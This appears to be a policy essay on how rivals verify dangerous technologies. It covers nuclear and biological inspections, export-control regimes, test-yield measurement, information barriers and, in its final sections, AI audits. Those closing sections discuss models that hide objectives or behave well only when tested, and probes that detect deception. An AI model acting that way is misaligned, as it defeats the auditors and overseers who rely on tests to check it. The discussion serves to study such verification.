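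American officials now had to imagine Soviet inspectors in plants that made stealth aircraft and advanced radar. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspection altogether. Critics inside the government called the old demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have allowed Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. In November 1987, weeks before the signing, the United States was still trying to keep some of its sites off the list. The next year William Burns, the director of the American arms control agency, told Congress that inspection anywhere and at any time would put national security at unnecessary risk.

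Another reason for the retreat, besides Moscow's new willingness, was that American officials could expect to have a less intrusive alternative. In late 1983 the Pentagon had asked the Sandia laboratory to propose ways of monitoring factory gates. The researchers began to concentrate on specific designs in 1986, and around that time they built a full-scale site to test the equipment. Still, the episode suggests that a state that demands inspection might not accept the same thing at home.

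### Biological sites and the trouble with equal visits

Reluctance to admit inspectors soon affected biological weapons as well. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the program's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Soviet institutes, and that December a Soviet team visited four sites in the United States. Ken Alibek, a member of the Soviet team, later defected and said that he had found no American weapons program, but that his superiors wanted a report that one existed.

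President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons program had existed. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed in a joint statement to allow visits to one another's non-military biological sites at any time, with sampling and interviews. Visits to military sites would follow on a reciprocal basis. Rules protecting confidential information applied to both kinds of visit.

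American and British teams visited several Russian civilian sites over the next two years. In early 1994 Russian teams made return visits, including to plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. The US Army had built one of these plants, in Indiana, during the Second World War to fill bombs with anthrax, and Pfizer had since used it to make antibiotics. The Russians treated its history as grounds for suspicion. American drug companies took the visits as a warning that inspections might expose their trade secrets.

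The United States, Britain and Russia never agreed on terms for visiting the military sites, and by 1996 the process had stalled. The Western governments wanted to see laboratories that had worked on Soviet weapons and that the Russian army still kept closed. They had promised Russia equal treatment, so for every site they asked it to open, one of them had to open a comparable site. Both countries ran secret research on defenses against biological attack, and neither wanted Russian officers in those laboratories. In the Nunn-Lugar program, mutual visits had made American access easier for Russia to accept. In this case, the Russian military was able to block further access by asking for equal treatment.

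Russia's generals might have kept their laboratories closed under any rules, but the American government was also reluctant to strengthen inspection. In a history of the Soviet program that Coe and Vaynman cite, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas find that the United States opposed new monitoring of the biological weapons ban in 1991 primarily to protect its own defensive research. The same concern and the drug companies' objections contributed to its rejection of an inspection protocol in 2001.

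### Nuclear operators review one another

Nuclear power plant operators found a form of inspection that rivals accepted much more easily. The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe and damaged public trust even in sound reactors. In May 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its members now run nearly all the world's commercial nuclear power plants, including those of India and Pakistan.

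WANO sends a team of specialists from other companies to a plant for two weeks or more. They watch the staff at work, interview them, examine the equipment and compare what they find with the best practice elsewhere. The team gives its findings to the plant's managers in confidence, and neither WANO nor the reviewers publish them. The reviewers' own plants will be reviewed in turn.

This removes much of the conflict in the worked example. The reviewers are not trying to catch a state hiding a weapon, so a visit needs no minimum level of inspection to be useful. Even a shallow review helps if it finds one faulty procedure. The security risk is low because a power plant holds few military secrets, and confidentiality protects the managers from embarrassment. The operator also wants to know about its faults, since an accident could destroy the company.

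WANO keeps its reviews confidential, so the public can't tell whether an operator has acted on a warning. WANO also cannot fine a plant or close it. The Tokyo Electric Power Company had belonged to WANO for two decades when a tsunami flooded its Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 and three reactors melted down. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how well staff ran a plant and paid little attention to whether its design could survive such a flood. Afterwards the members widened the reviews to cover design and preparation for severe accidents, and agreed that every plant should be reviewed at least every four years.

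### A convention without inspectors

Governments adopted their own agreement, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in 1994, and it took effect in 1996. It covers civilian nuclear power plants on land, and its parties include the United States, Russia and China. Each party must have an independent regulator, assess the safety of its plants and plan for emergencies. The convention sets out general principles instead of detailed technical standards, and its preamble leaves responsibility for safety with the state where the plant stands.

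The convention has no inspectors. Every three years each party reports on its own plants, the other parties send questions, and they all meet in Vienna to discuss the answers confidentially. A government that reports honestly may get useful advice, and one that has neglected its reactors may face awkward questions but no penalty. A party can conceal a fault by leaving it out of the report, and the others may have no way of knowing.

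In 2013, after Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the convention that would have required designers and builders of nuclear plants to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the plant for a long time. The most contentious part applied the same aims to existing plants, many of which dated from the 1970s and 1980s and could have needed expensive alterations.

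European governments largely supported the proposed Swiss amendment, while the United States and Russia opposed it. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave the parties under different obligations in the meantime, because an amendment binds only those that ratify it. The cost of refitting old reactors probably mattered as well. At a diplomatic conference in Vienna in February 2015, the parties concluded that they could not agree on the amendment and unanimously adopted a declaration instead. The declaration repeats much of the Swiss text but is not legally binding. Under it, existing plants should receive "reasonably practicable" improvements, and each government decides which those are.

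## How treaties and export-control regimes open or close the way

India and Pakistan both belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, so their officials meet their American, Russian and Chinese counterparts in Vienna to discuss reactors. But neither has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and for years that kept India from buying most nuclear equipment abroad, including equipment that could have made its reactors safer.

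Membership in a treaty or an export-control regime can determine whether safety help is legal. A state that wants the help may join and accept inspectors to get it. A government that feels unfairly shut out may block other agreements that the members want.

### The legal case against locks for Pakistan

The NPT of 1968 counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. Pakistan is legally a non-nuclear-weapon state, regardless of how many warheads it builds.

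Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They also may not "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to manufacture or otherwise acquire such weapons. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock, not a weapon, so the case against supplying it rested mainly on the ban on assistance.

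Lawyers could argue this either way. A modern PAL is part of the warhead and has no other use, so an engineer who explains how to build one in is arguably helping to manufacture the warhead. But Pakistan already knew how to make nuclear weapons, and a lock does nothing to help one explode. George Bunn, who helped draft the treaty as the top lawyer at the American arms control agency, thought the treaty was unclear on this kind of help, according to CJR's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007). He was more confident that other American laws and international commitments would prohibit it.

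The main American law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, treats information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists. Officials may share it with a foreign government only under a few narrow provisions. One of them covers allies that have already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons of their own. The United States works with Britain under an agreement of this kind but had none with Pakistan.

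In practice, as CJR explains, the government could often share equipment with some use outside nuclear weapons, such as fences and radiation detectors. It could not share equipment useful only in a weapon, even for safety. Ding draws almost the same line between simple help that stays outside the warhead and complex help that goes into it. We therefore can't tell from Pakistan's case whether the law or the complexity of the lock stopped the transfer.

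### How much the law decided

The best evidence that the law was decisive comes from a New York Times investigation quoted by Arms Control Wonk. Many of the US government's nuclear experts wanted to share permissive action links (PALs), but State Department officials ruled that a transfer would violate both the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and American law, and they prevailed.

Yet the government debated the question at least twice, after Pakistan's tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of September 2001. The relevant law had hardly changed in between, so officials would have had little reason to reopen the question if they had thought the law was clear.

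American dealings with China also suggest that legal objections were not the only reason for refusing help. In 1982 the Department of Energy cited the NPT when it refused to help China with PALs. But China had tested its first bomb in 1964, so the treaty's ban on assisting non-nuclear-weapon states did not apply to it. In the early 1990s the Clinton administration again withheld PALs, because it feared revealing too much about American weapons.

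Officials who wanted to help another country sometimes found a way. American experts gave French weapons designers only negative guidance, or yes-or-no answers, partly to stay within the Atomic Energy Act. Something similar may have happened with Pakistan. CJR cites a report by NBC producer Robert Windrem that in 2003 the United States secretly gave Pakistani scientists technology and training to develop their own permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The Times reported that Washington had shared ideas about such safeguards but not the technology, and did not make clear which country had received them. The two accounts are compatible if the Americans explained how a lock works and the Pakistanis built it.

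Congress can also change the law. The Atomic Energy Act governs civilian nuclear trade as well, and since 1978 it has generally required buyers without recognized nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. In December 2006 Congress allowed the president to waive that rule for India, because the Bush administration wanted closer relations with New Delhi. An exemption for warhead locks would have been harder to pass, and no president seems to have asked for one.

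The legal objection probably mattered most inside the government, where opponents of the transfer could use it to win without proving that a lock would give away secrets. Officials also had a practical reason to respect the treaty, even though it was unclear. The journalist Steve Coll told CJR that some of them feared bending the NPT for Pakistan would weaken the American case against Iran, which rested on the same treaty.

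### Fuel for Tarapur

Civilian reactors come under looser rules, which do make an exception for safety. Seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 (Hibbs, 2017, *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*). Canada and the United States said that India had made the device with material they had supplied for peaceful use. The group now has 48 members and decides by consensus.

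In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the full-scope safeguards rule, under which members should not sell reactors, reactor fuel or other specialized nuclear goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect all of that state's nuclear activities. India could not meet this condition without opening its weapons program to inspectors.

The safety exception still lets a member supply such a state if the goods are "deemed essential for the safe operation of existing facilities" and the facility is under inspection. A clear example would be a replacement for a worn-out cooling pump.

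In 2001 Russia used the exception to send uranium fuel to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, on India's west coast. Nearly all the other members thought this broke the guidelines, and their reading seems better. A reactor needs fuel to produce electricity, but an operator who runs out can shut it down, which usually makes it safer. Russia could point out that the guidelines do not specify who decides whether the goods are essential. It suspended the supply in 2004.

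In 2006 Russia invoked the same exception for the same reactors, and this time met little opposition. The guidelines had not changed, but in 2005 the United States had announced that it would negotiate its own nuclear agreement with India. The United States was about to ask the group for a much larger exemption, so it was in a poor position to object to a shipment of fuel.

A safety exception in an export-control regime covers only what the other members will tolerate, which depends a good deal on what they want from the buyer. If a supplier stretches the exception to cover ordinary trade, the other members have reason to doubt its next request, even if that request really concerns safety.

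The United States has also withheld safety help to punish a country. In the mid-1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began exchanging safety information with its Indian counterpart. India had good reason to want this, because a 1993 turbine hall fire at Narora, east of Delhi, had left a reactor without electrical power for about 17 hours. After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Washington suspended the exchanges until 2003.

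The suspension of technical meetings did nothing about India's warheads, and the people most likely to suffer from it were those who lived near Indian reactors. It was also a very small deterrent to other states considering a nuclear test, compared with the economic sanctions that the United States imposed at the same time. Its defenders can still argue that such states should expect to lose these privileges.

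### Joining a treaty to get supplies

Refusing to supply states outside a treaty makes more sense if it persuades them to join. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) argues that nuclear trade has worked this way. After India's 1974 test, most major suppliers began to require their customers to join nonproliferation agreements. Gibbons concludes from case studies of governments deciding whether to join that access to nuclear technology was an effective way to persuade them. A state that joins the NPT has to admit IAEA inspectors to its nuclear plants, and will face greater consequences if it later decides to build a bomb.

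A supplier that helps only treaty members may give other countries a reason to join, but it loses most of its influence over those that stay out. Hibbs (2016), in *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy*, reports that after India's nuclear test, American officials considered refusing new nuclear agreements with any country outside the NPT to encourage the holdouts to join. They also worried about losing useful ties with countries that would never join but might accept inspection of particular plants.

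It is hard to tell how many states joined the NPT to gain access to nuclear supplies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group first discussed the full-scope rule in 1977 but did not adopt it until 1992, when several of the nuclear programs that had worried its members were already winding down. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, but they had agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants, before the rule was adopted. Access to supplies may have made it easier for them to complete a change they had already begun.

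The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, puts similar pressure on states that stay out. It sorts chemicals into three lists according to the danger they pose and how much industry uses them. Members may trade chemicals on the first list, the most dangerous, only with each other, in small amounts and for a few purposes such as medical research. Since April 2000 the convention has also barred members from trading chemicals on the second list with non-members. One of these is thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes but which is also a direct precursor of mustard gas. For chemicals on the third list, a buyer in a non-member state must provide a certificate stating how it will use them.

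The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on trade with non-members influenced the debate in the United States. The American chemical manufacturers' association warned that staying out could put up to $600 million a year in exports at risk. Its members lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention, even though they would have to admit foreign inspectors to their plants, and the Senate approved it in April 1997. Egypt and North Korea have never joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Trade limits seem to work best on a country that has a large chemical industry and no strong wish to keep chemical weapons.

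Supplying nuclear technology in return for membership can also backfire. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), the political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries that received technical assistance from the IAEA related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes mining uranium and making reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Such help teaches skills that a weapons program needs. A government that already wants a bomb also has more reason to request this help, so the help may not have caused all of the difference.

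Both findings can be true at once. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 states are undecided about joining the NPT, and each has a 10% chance of starting a weapons program if it stays outside. If none joined, the expected number of programs would be 20 × 0.10 = 2. An offer of help persuades 15 of them to join. Membership alone would cut each one's risk to 5%, but the help raises it to 7.5%. The expected number is now 15 × 0.075 + 5 × 0.10, or about 1.6. A researcher who compared members with and without help would find that help raised the risk by half, even though the offer reduced the expected number of programs. If the help raised the members' risk to 10%, the offer would not change the expected number.

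These findings matter less for safety assistance than for nuclear assistance in general. Advice on fire protection or guarding a reactor teaches very little about making a bomb, so a supplier can offer it as an incentive to join a treaty with less risk of helping a weapons program. Such advice is probably a weaker incentive than a new reactor, though.

### India's waiver and Pakistan's exclusion

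In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the full-scope rule. India remained outside the NPT and kept its weapons, but it could now import reactors and fuel. The United States first considered asking the group to set criteria that any state in India's position would have to meet. Later the United States, France and Russia, which all hoped to sell reactors to India, insisted on an exception for India alone. Hibbs adds that Washington put diplomatic pressure on governments that had reservations.

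India has joined three of the four main export-control regimes, while Pakistan has joined none. China belongs to only one, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where it can block new members.

| Regime | What it controls | India | Pakistan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear goods and knowledge | Waiver in 2008, but not a member | No waiver, not a member | Member since 2004 |
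| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, drones and their parts | Joined in 2016 | Not a member | Not a member |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and goods with military uses | Joined in 2017 | Not a member | Not a member |
| Australia Group | Materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | Joined in 2018 | Not a member | Not a member |

The Indian government objects to the NPT because it permanently divides countries into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. India promised to separate its civilian and military plants, open 14 reactors to inspectors and continue a voluntary halt to nuclear tests. It also argues that a country does not have to be in the NPT to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France's case partly supports this, since France helped found the group in 1975 but did not join the treaty until 1992. The group's published list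 treats NPT membership as a factor to consider, not a strict condition.

Pakistan's government wants the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to set the same criteria for every nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It says that imported fuel for India's power reactors leaves more of India's own uranium for bombs. Sheikh (2025), a Pakistani researcher, argues for equal treatment in *The NSG, Non-NPT States, and the Future of Nonproliferation Norms* and points out that eight Indian reactors stayed closed to inspectors. She also questions India's record on nuclear safety, citing thefts and an accidental missile launch, and concludes that the United States overlooked these problems because it wanted a partner against China.

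The weakest part of Pakistan's case for joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group is its own record. From the mid-1980s until 2003, a black-market network based in Pakistan sold nuclear technology abroad. Pakistan has since tightened its export laws, and India also broke its suppliers' trust with its 1974 test. But the network sold to other would-be nuclear states, which is what the group exists to prevent. Common membership criteria might have kept Pakistan out for a time, but the government would at least have known what it had to do to join.

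Pakistan was able to retaliate at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus. In 2009 the Conference agreed to start talks on a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, which would probably have brought inspectors into plants that had never been inspected. Pakistan blocked the talks, and its ambassador cited the waiver for India as a reason. Pakistan might have blocked them anyway, because it had a smaller stock of material than India and was expanding its production, but the waiver gave it a public justification that other governments found hard to dismiss.

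China has also bargained over its exclusion. By 2015, according to Hibbs, it would not support India's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group as long as the United States kept China out of the missile regime. The United States was unwilling to admit China, especially because of alleged Chinese missile exports to North Korea and Pakistan. China later publicly demanded that India first join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would require India to give up its nuclear weapons. Some members of the group and senior Indian diplomats thought the real motive was rivalry, since membership would strengthen India's claim to a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council. Outsiders can't easily tell whether admitting a government that complains of exclusion would end its opposition or lead it to find another reason to object.

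In 2016 Rafael Grossi, a former chairman of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, drafted nine commitments for states outside the NPT that wanted to join. India agreed in principle that once admitted it would not block Pakistan. But Pakistan would still have had to wait while India joined the group that would decide Pakistan's application, and Zamir Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador, complained that the formula mainly served India. The group has not admitted either country.

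### The Australia Group and the protocol of 2001

The Australia Group caused a similar quarrel over biological weapons. Western governments formed it in 1985, after Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons made using materials bought from Western companies. The members agree on which chemicals and equipment to control, and in the early 1990s they added germs, toxins and equipment such as large fermenters.

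Several developing countries thought these controls broke a promise in Article X of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which gives parties the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Iran and others asked why a country that had renounced biological weapons should still need a Western license to buy a fermenter for making vaccines. The suppliers replied that Article III forbids helping anyone to make such weapons, and that signing the convention did not prove compliance, since the Soviet Union had signed it and kept making them.

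In 1992, while governments were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Australia Group's members undertook to review their export controls, aiming to remove them for countries that fully complied with the convention. They kept the controls after it took effect. This made the argument worse, because developing countries had reason to doubt a similar offer of easier trade in return for biological inspections.

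From 1995 to 2001, states negotiated a protocol that would add declarations, visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. Iran, Pakistan, China and India were among the countries that wanted it to ease export controls between parties, or at least to let a country challenge a refused license. Western governments would not let the protocol weaken the Australia Group. The chairman's compromise text of 2001 left the group's controls in place and offered the critics consultations and promises of cooperation.

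In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that changing it would not help. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that it would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American officials also feared that it would undermine export controls, but this was one of several objections, and the failure to satisfy Iran or Pakistan did not force Washington to withdraw. The dispute over export controls did more harm by taking up years of negotiation and leaving fewer governments with a strong interest in saving the protocol.

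Commercial secrets probably mattered more. A drug company may have spent years developing a strain of bacteria and the conditions in which it grows best. An inspector who swabs a fermenter to look for anthrax could carry away that strain. American chemical companies had faced inspections too, but they stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out of the chemical convention. The biological protocol offered drug companies little in return for the risk.

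India, which had long criticized export-control groups, joined the Australia Group in 2018. Joining changed its attitude more than two decades of argument about Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention had.

### Sanctions and industrial accidents

Economic sanctions shut a country out of far more trade than an export-control regime does, and they may make its factories less safe. McLean and Whang (2019), in *Do sanctions spell disaster?*, compare sanctions to a recession. Factories under sanctions produce less, so there are fewer chances for an accident. But their owners also earn less and cut costs, including spending on safety. McLean and Whang expect the cuts in safety spending to outweigh the effect of lower output, so that accidents do more damage overall.

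The research finds that sanctions increased the damage from accidents in countries that are not democracies, but did not affect it in democracies. A government that voters can remove has a stronger reason to enforce safety rules when companies try to save money. This finding is awkward for the countries that impose sanctions, since their targets are often autocracies. Autocracies may also report their accidents less fully, in which case the available figures would understate the damage.

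The study covers industrial accidents in general, so it can't show what happens when a state loses access to safety equipment for one dangerous technology. But it suggests that a safety exception like the one for nuclear reactors would solve only part of the problem, because a refinery under sanctions may no longer have the money to buy new gas detectors, even if the government imposing the sanctions licenses their sale.

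## How a check can answer one question and reveal little else

Even when the law lets a rival examine a dangerous technology, the state that owns it has to limit what else the rival learns. This is easier if the two sides agree on one narrow question and on a measurement that reveals little beyond the answer. American and Soviet scientists tried this in 1988, when each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

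### Measuring a rival's explosion

The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to know whether the other's underground tests stayed below 150 kilotons, the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. Neither had ratified the treaty, though both said they observed it. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union. Officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

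Some of the error came from geology. Hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so a formula based on Nevada tests overstates the size of explosions in colder rock. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Nevada formula estimated an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. American analysts adjusted their estimates for Soviet sites by only about half as much as the data suggested, and through the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

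The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions on site with a technique called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten meters from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable. Technicians send electrical pulses through the cable to measure how fast it shortens, and a faster shock wave means a larger explosion. Near 150 kilotons, an error of one meter in the distance between the explosion and the crushed end of the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

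Weapons laboratories can also work out a yield from the radioactive debris. According to Lamb's *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (1988), governments do not usually consider this method for treaties because debris can reveal a good deal about a bomb's design. CORRTEX reveals less but still carries risks. Its cable picks up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, and a detailed analysis of that pulse would reveal how the weapon was built and how well it worked. Visitors also have to examine the outside of the canister that holds the bomb, because the canister's shape can distort the reading, and they spend about ten weeks at the site while the host prepares the test.

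American engineers designed recording equipment that did not capture the pulse. Lamb points out that the United States could require the same design for any Soviet equipment in Nevada, and could put the recorders inside metal enclosures that block stray signals.

Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the Joint Verification Experiment in December 1987, and each country sent 20 specialists to the other's test site the following month. By June 1988 the United States had 34 technicians in the Soviet Union. Opening one test to measurement did not oblige the Americans to open their others. The Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reports that they carried out a double test in Nevada in June while Soviet scientists were at the site, and kept the exact size of each device secret.

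The American half of the experiment took place on August 17, 1988. CORRTEX measured the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the Americans' preferred method showed they had cheated. The State Department replied that the test complied with the treaty, and it may well have been right. American officials claimed CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 163 is compatible with a true yield of 125.

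The Soviet half followed at Semipalatinsk in September. The American government refused to publish the yield, although the Soviet government had given permission, so outside scientists could not use that test to compare the two methods.

In June 1990 the two countries signed new rules for checking the treaty. Each could send inspectors to the other's tests above 35 kilotons, and for tests above 50 kilotons could use CORRTEX and seismic stations inside the other country. The host could escort the inspectors at all times, examine their equipment, search their baggage and require devices that kept the instruments from recording too much. The Senate approved the treaty in September, and it entered into force on December 11, according to the Arms Control Association.

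The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) concluded that these measures were good enough. To hide a 300-kiloton test, the Soviet Union would have had to set it off in an enormous cavity that muffled the seismic signal. Digging the cavity in secret would have taken years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The committee was less satisfied with American precautions, and complained that nobody had yet fully assessed what Soviet inspectors might learn in Nevada.

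The experiment had little direct effect on cheating. CORRTEX works only on a test that the host has announced, because someone has to drill a hole for it first. The Soviet Union's last test was in October 1990, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet explosion under the new rules.

The experiment's political effect was larger, though it is hard to say by how much. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, a collection of documents and recollections, credits it with making ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine think seismic methods would have been adequate all along if the United States had calibrated them properly, and that Washington raised doubts about them to put off a complete test ban. Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted such a ban, but a former Pentagon official said much the same about his colleagues. The experiment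 may have mattered mainly because it gave reluctant officials a method they had chosen themselves.

### From an escorted visit to a green light

The 1990 rules are an example of managed access, or inspection under agreed limits on what inspectors may see, measure and take away. Britain and Norway later practiced it for a harder task, confirming that a state has dismantled a nuclear warhead. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty its inspectors must not learn how a warhead works.

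Britain and Norway began working together in 2007 and held an exercise in Norway in 2009. They swapped roles, so Norwegians played the state with nuclear weapons and British experts played the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. In a second exercise, in Britain in 2010, the British were the hosts.

In this kind of inspection, the two sides first agree which object to follow and what to confirm about it. The host covers or removes other secret items and searches the inspectors for hidden cameras and recorders. The inspectors check the workshop for spare radioactive material and other ways out, then wait outside while the host's technicians take the weapon apart. Afterwards, the inspectors seal the containers that come out and search the room again.

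If everyone follows the procedure, the inspectors can be fairly confident that nobody switched the object while it was out of sight. But they still can't tell whether it was a warhead in the first place. They need to measure it, and a full measurement would reveal its design.

An information barrier is meant to let inspectors check an object without learning much else about it. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on one from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, a plan to let the agency monitor plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. A technician places a closed container next to the detectors. One detector records gamma rays, whose energies show whether the container holds plutonium and whether that plutonium is the kind used in weapons. Another counts neutrons, which gives an estimate of the mass. A computer in a shielded cabinet compares the results with agreed thresholds.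 The inspectors see only a green or red light for each result, and the computer does not keep the measurements.

The thresholds have to stay fixed. A single green light for "more than 2 kilograms" reveals little about a component's mass, but inspectors who could choose a new threshold each time could halve the possible range with every measurement, just as repeated yes-or-no answers reveal a design in negative guidance. Five measurements would narrow a range of 8 kilograms to a quarter of a kilogram.

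By 2002 the three parties had worked out the technology in some detail and drafted a model legal agreement. Neither the United States nor Russia went on to place any weapon material under the system, so it is only a prototype for how two rivals might check each other's warheads.

### Two governments and one machine

The host worries that an information barrier contains a hidden memory or transmitter, while the inspector worries about a hidden switch that turns the light green for a container full of something else. Either side can build the machine, but the other must then be satisfied that it does only what the agreement allows. Whichever side last had the machine alone could have altered it.

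One answer is to build ten identical machines, then let the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home. If the host has altered one machine, there is a 90% chance that it will be among the nine the inspectors can take apart. A host that alters more machines is more likely to get caught.

This works only if the inspectors can recognize an altered machine. It doesn't protect either side from a flaw in the shared design or in a batch of chips, because all ten machines would have it. The inspectors also can't take home the machine they used, because the host won't let it leave after it has measured a real warhead.

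British and Norwegian engineers tried to reduce the problem by jointly designing a barrier simple enough for both to understand every part. Joint design is probably the best available approach, but it would be harder for two governments that suspect each other of sabotage. Nobody has yet shown two rivals a machine that both would trust with a real warhead.

### What an auditor can learn from outputs, records and weights

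An AI developer faces the same choice about how much access to give visitors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits, which describe how much an auditor can catch at each depth of access. They stress that their cost estimates are loose.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
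| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions; staff | Negligence; a choice of only the favorable test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
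| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full; any record, system or employee | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tests of the hardware and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new ways to cheat |

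Outputs alone can show that a model has an ability, such as writing a working program to break into a computer. In such a test, the developer reveals little more than it would to a paying customer, except how the model behaves in unreleased versions or with its filters switched off.

Internal records and interviews show whether the developer behaves as it claims. An auditor can repeat some of the developer's tests and see whether the scores match, or compare a release checklist with what the staff remember. But a rival's intelligence service would want the same records, and a description of the developer's security measures would help a thief plan a break-in.

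With the weights, an auditor can also look for signs of deception inside the model, but could copy it as well.

Brundage and colleagues do not expect a very skeptical party to rely on a level 3 audit when the stakes are very high. They designed level 4 with arms control in mind and mention US-China agreements as a possible use. In January they thought level 4 might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. A company can therefore offer a rival government a level 1 audit now without exposing much, but that government would have to take most of the company's statements on trust.

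### When a clean test proves little

Even a well-designed test of outputs has trouble showing that something is absent. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests therefore cannot verify some of the safety claims governments now care about most, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during the test produces the same results as a model that never had one.

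Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests of behavior can show that a model has an ability, or measure how often it makes a certain kind of error. But new laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model is free of deception or hidden objectives. Of the seven laws and guidelines they examine most closely, none fully matches what outside testers can check with the access they usually get.

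A clean test can't prove that a model has no hidden objective, but it can be evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that testing would detect it half the time. After a clean test, the chance is (0.10 × 0.5) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5), or about 5%. If testing would detect it only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9.5%.

The auditor can't work out this rate from the test results, which makes the problem worse between rivals. A company has some reason to want its own model's faults found, but a government that wanted to deceive an inspector could train the model to behave well whenever it seemed to be being tested.

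Evidence from inside the model could help. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a pattern in the numbers a model computes while it produces an answer. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. In another, teams searched a model for an objective that researchers had planted in it. The teams with tools for studying the model's internals did much better than a team without access to its data. This result is harder to interpret, because the data may have helped as much as the tools.

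The probe's alarms are also less reliable if deception is rare. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 answers include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe catches up to 99 of them. It also flags about 999 honest answers, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. That may be enough to help an auditor decide where to look, but not to justify accusing a rival of cheating.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for studying a model's internals are not mature enough to settle these questions. They propose adding some of these methods to the voluntary testing that developers already allow before release. An outside tester would need access to the model's internal computations, which rivals are especially unlikely to grant without a way to protect the weights.

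### Running the test in a sealed computer

Several proposals try to do for AI what the information barrier does for plutonium. They are at very different stages.

| Proposal | What goes in | What comes out | Maturity | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed computing environment | A model from one side and a test from the other, both encrypted | An agreed result, such as a score | A pilot on small systems | Someone breaks the security of the chip |
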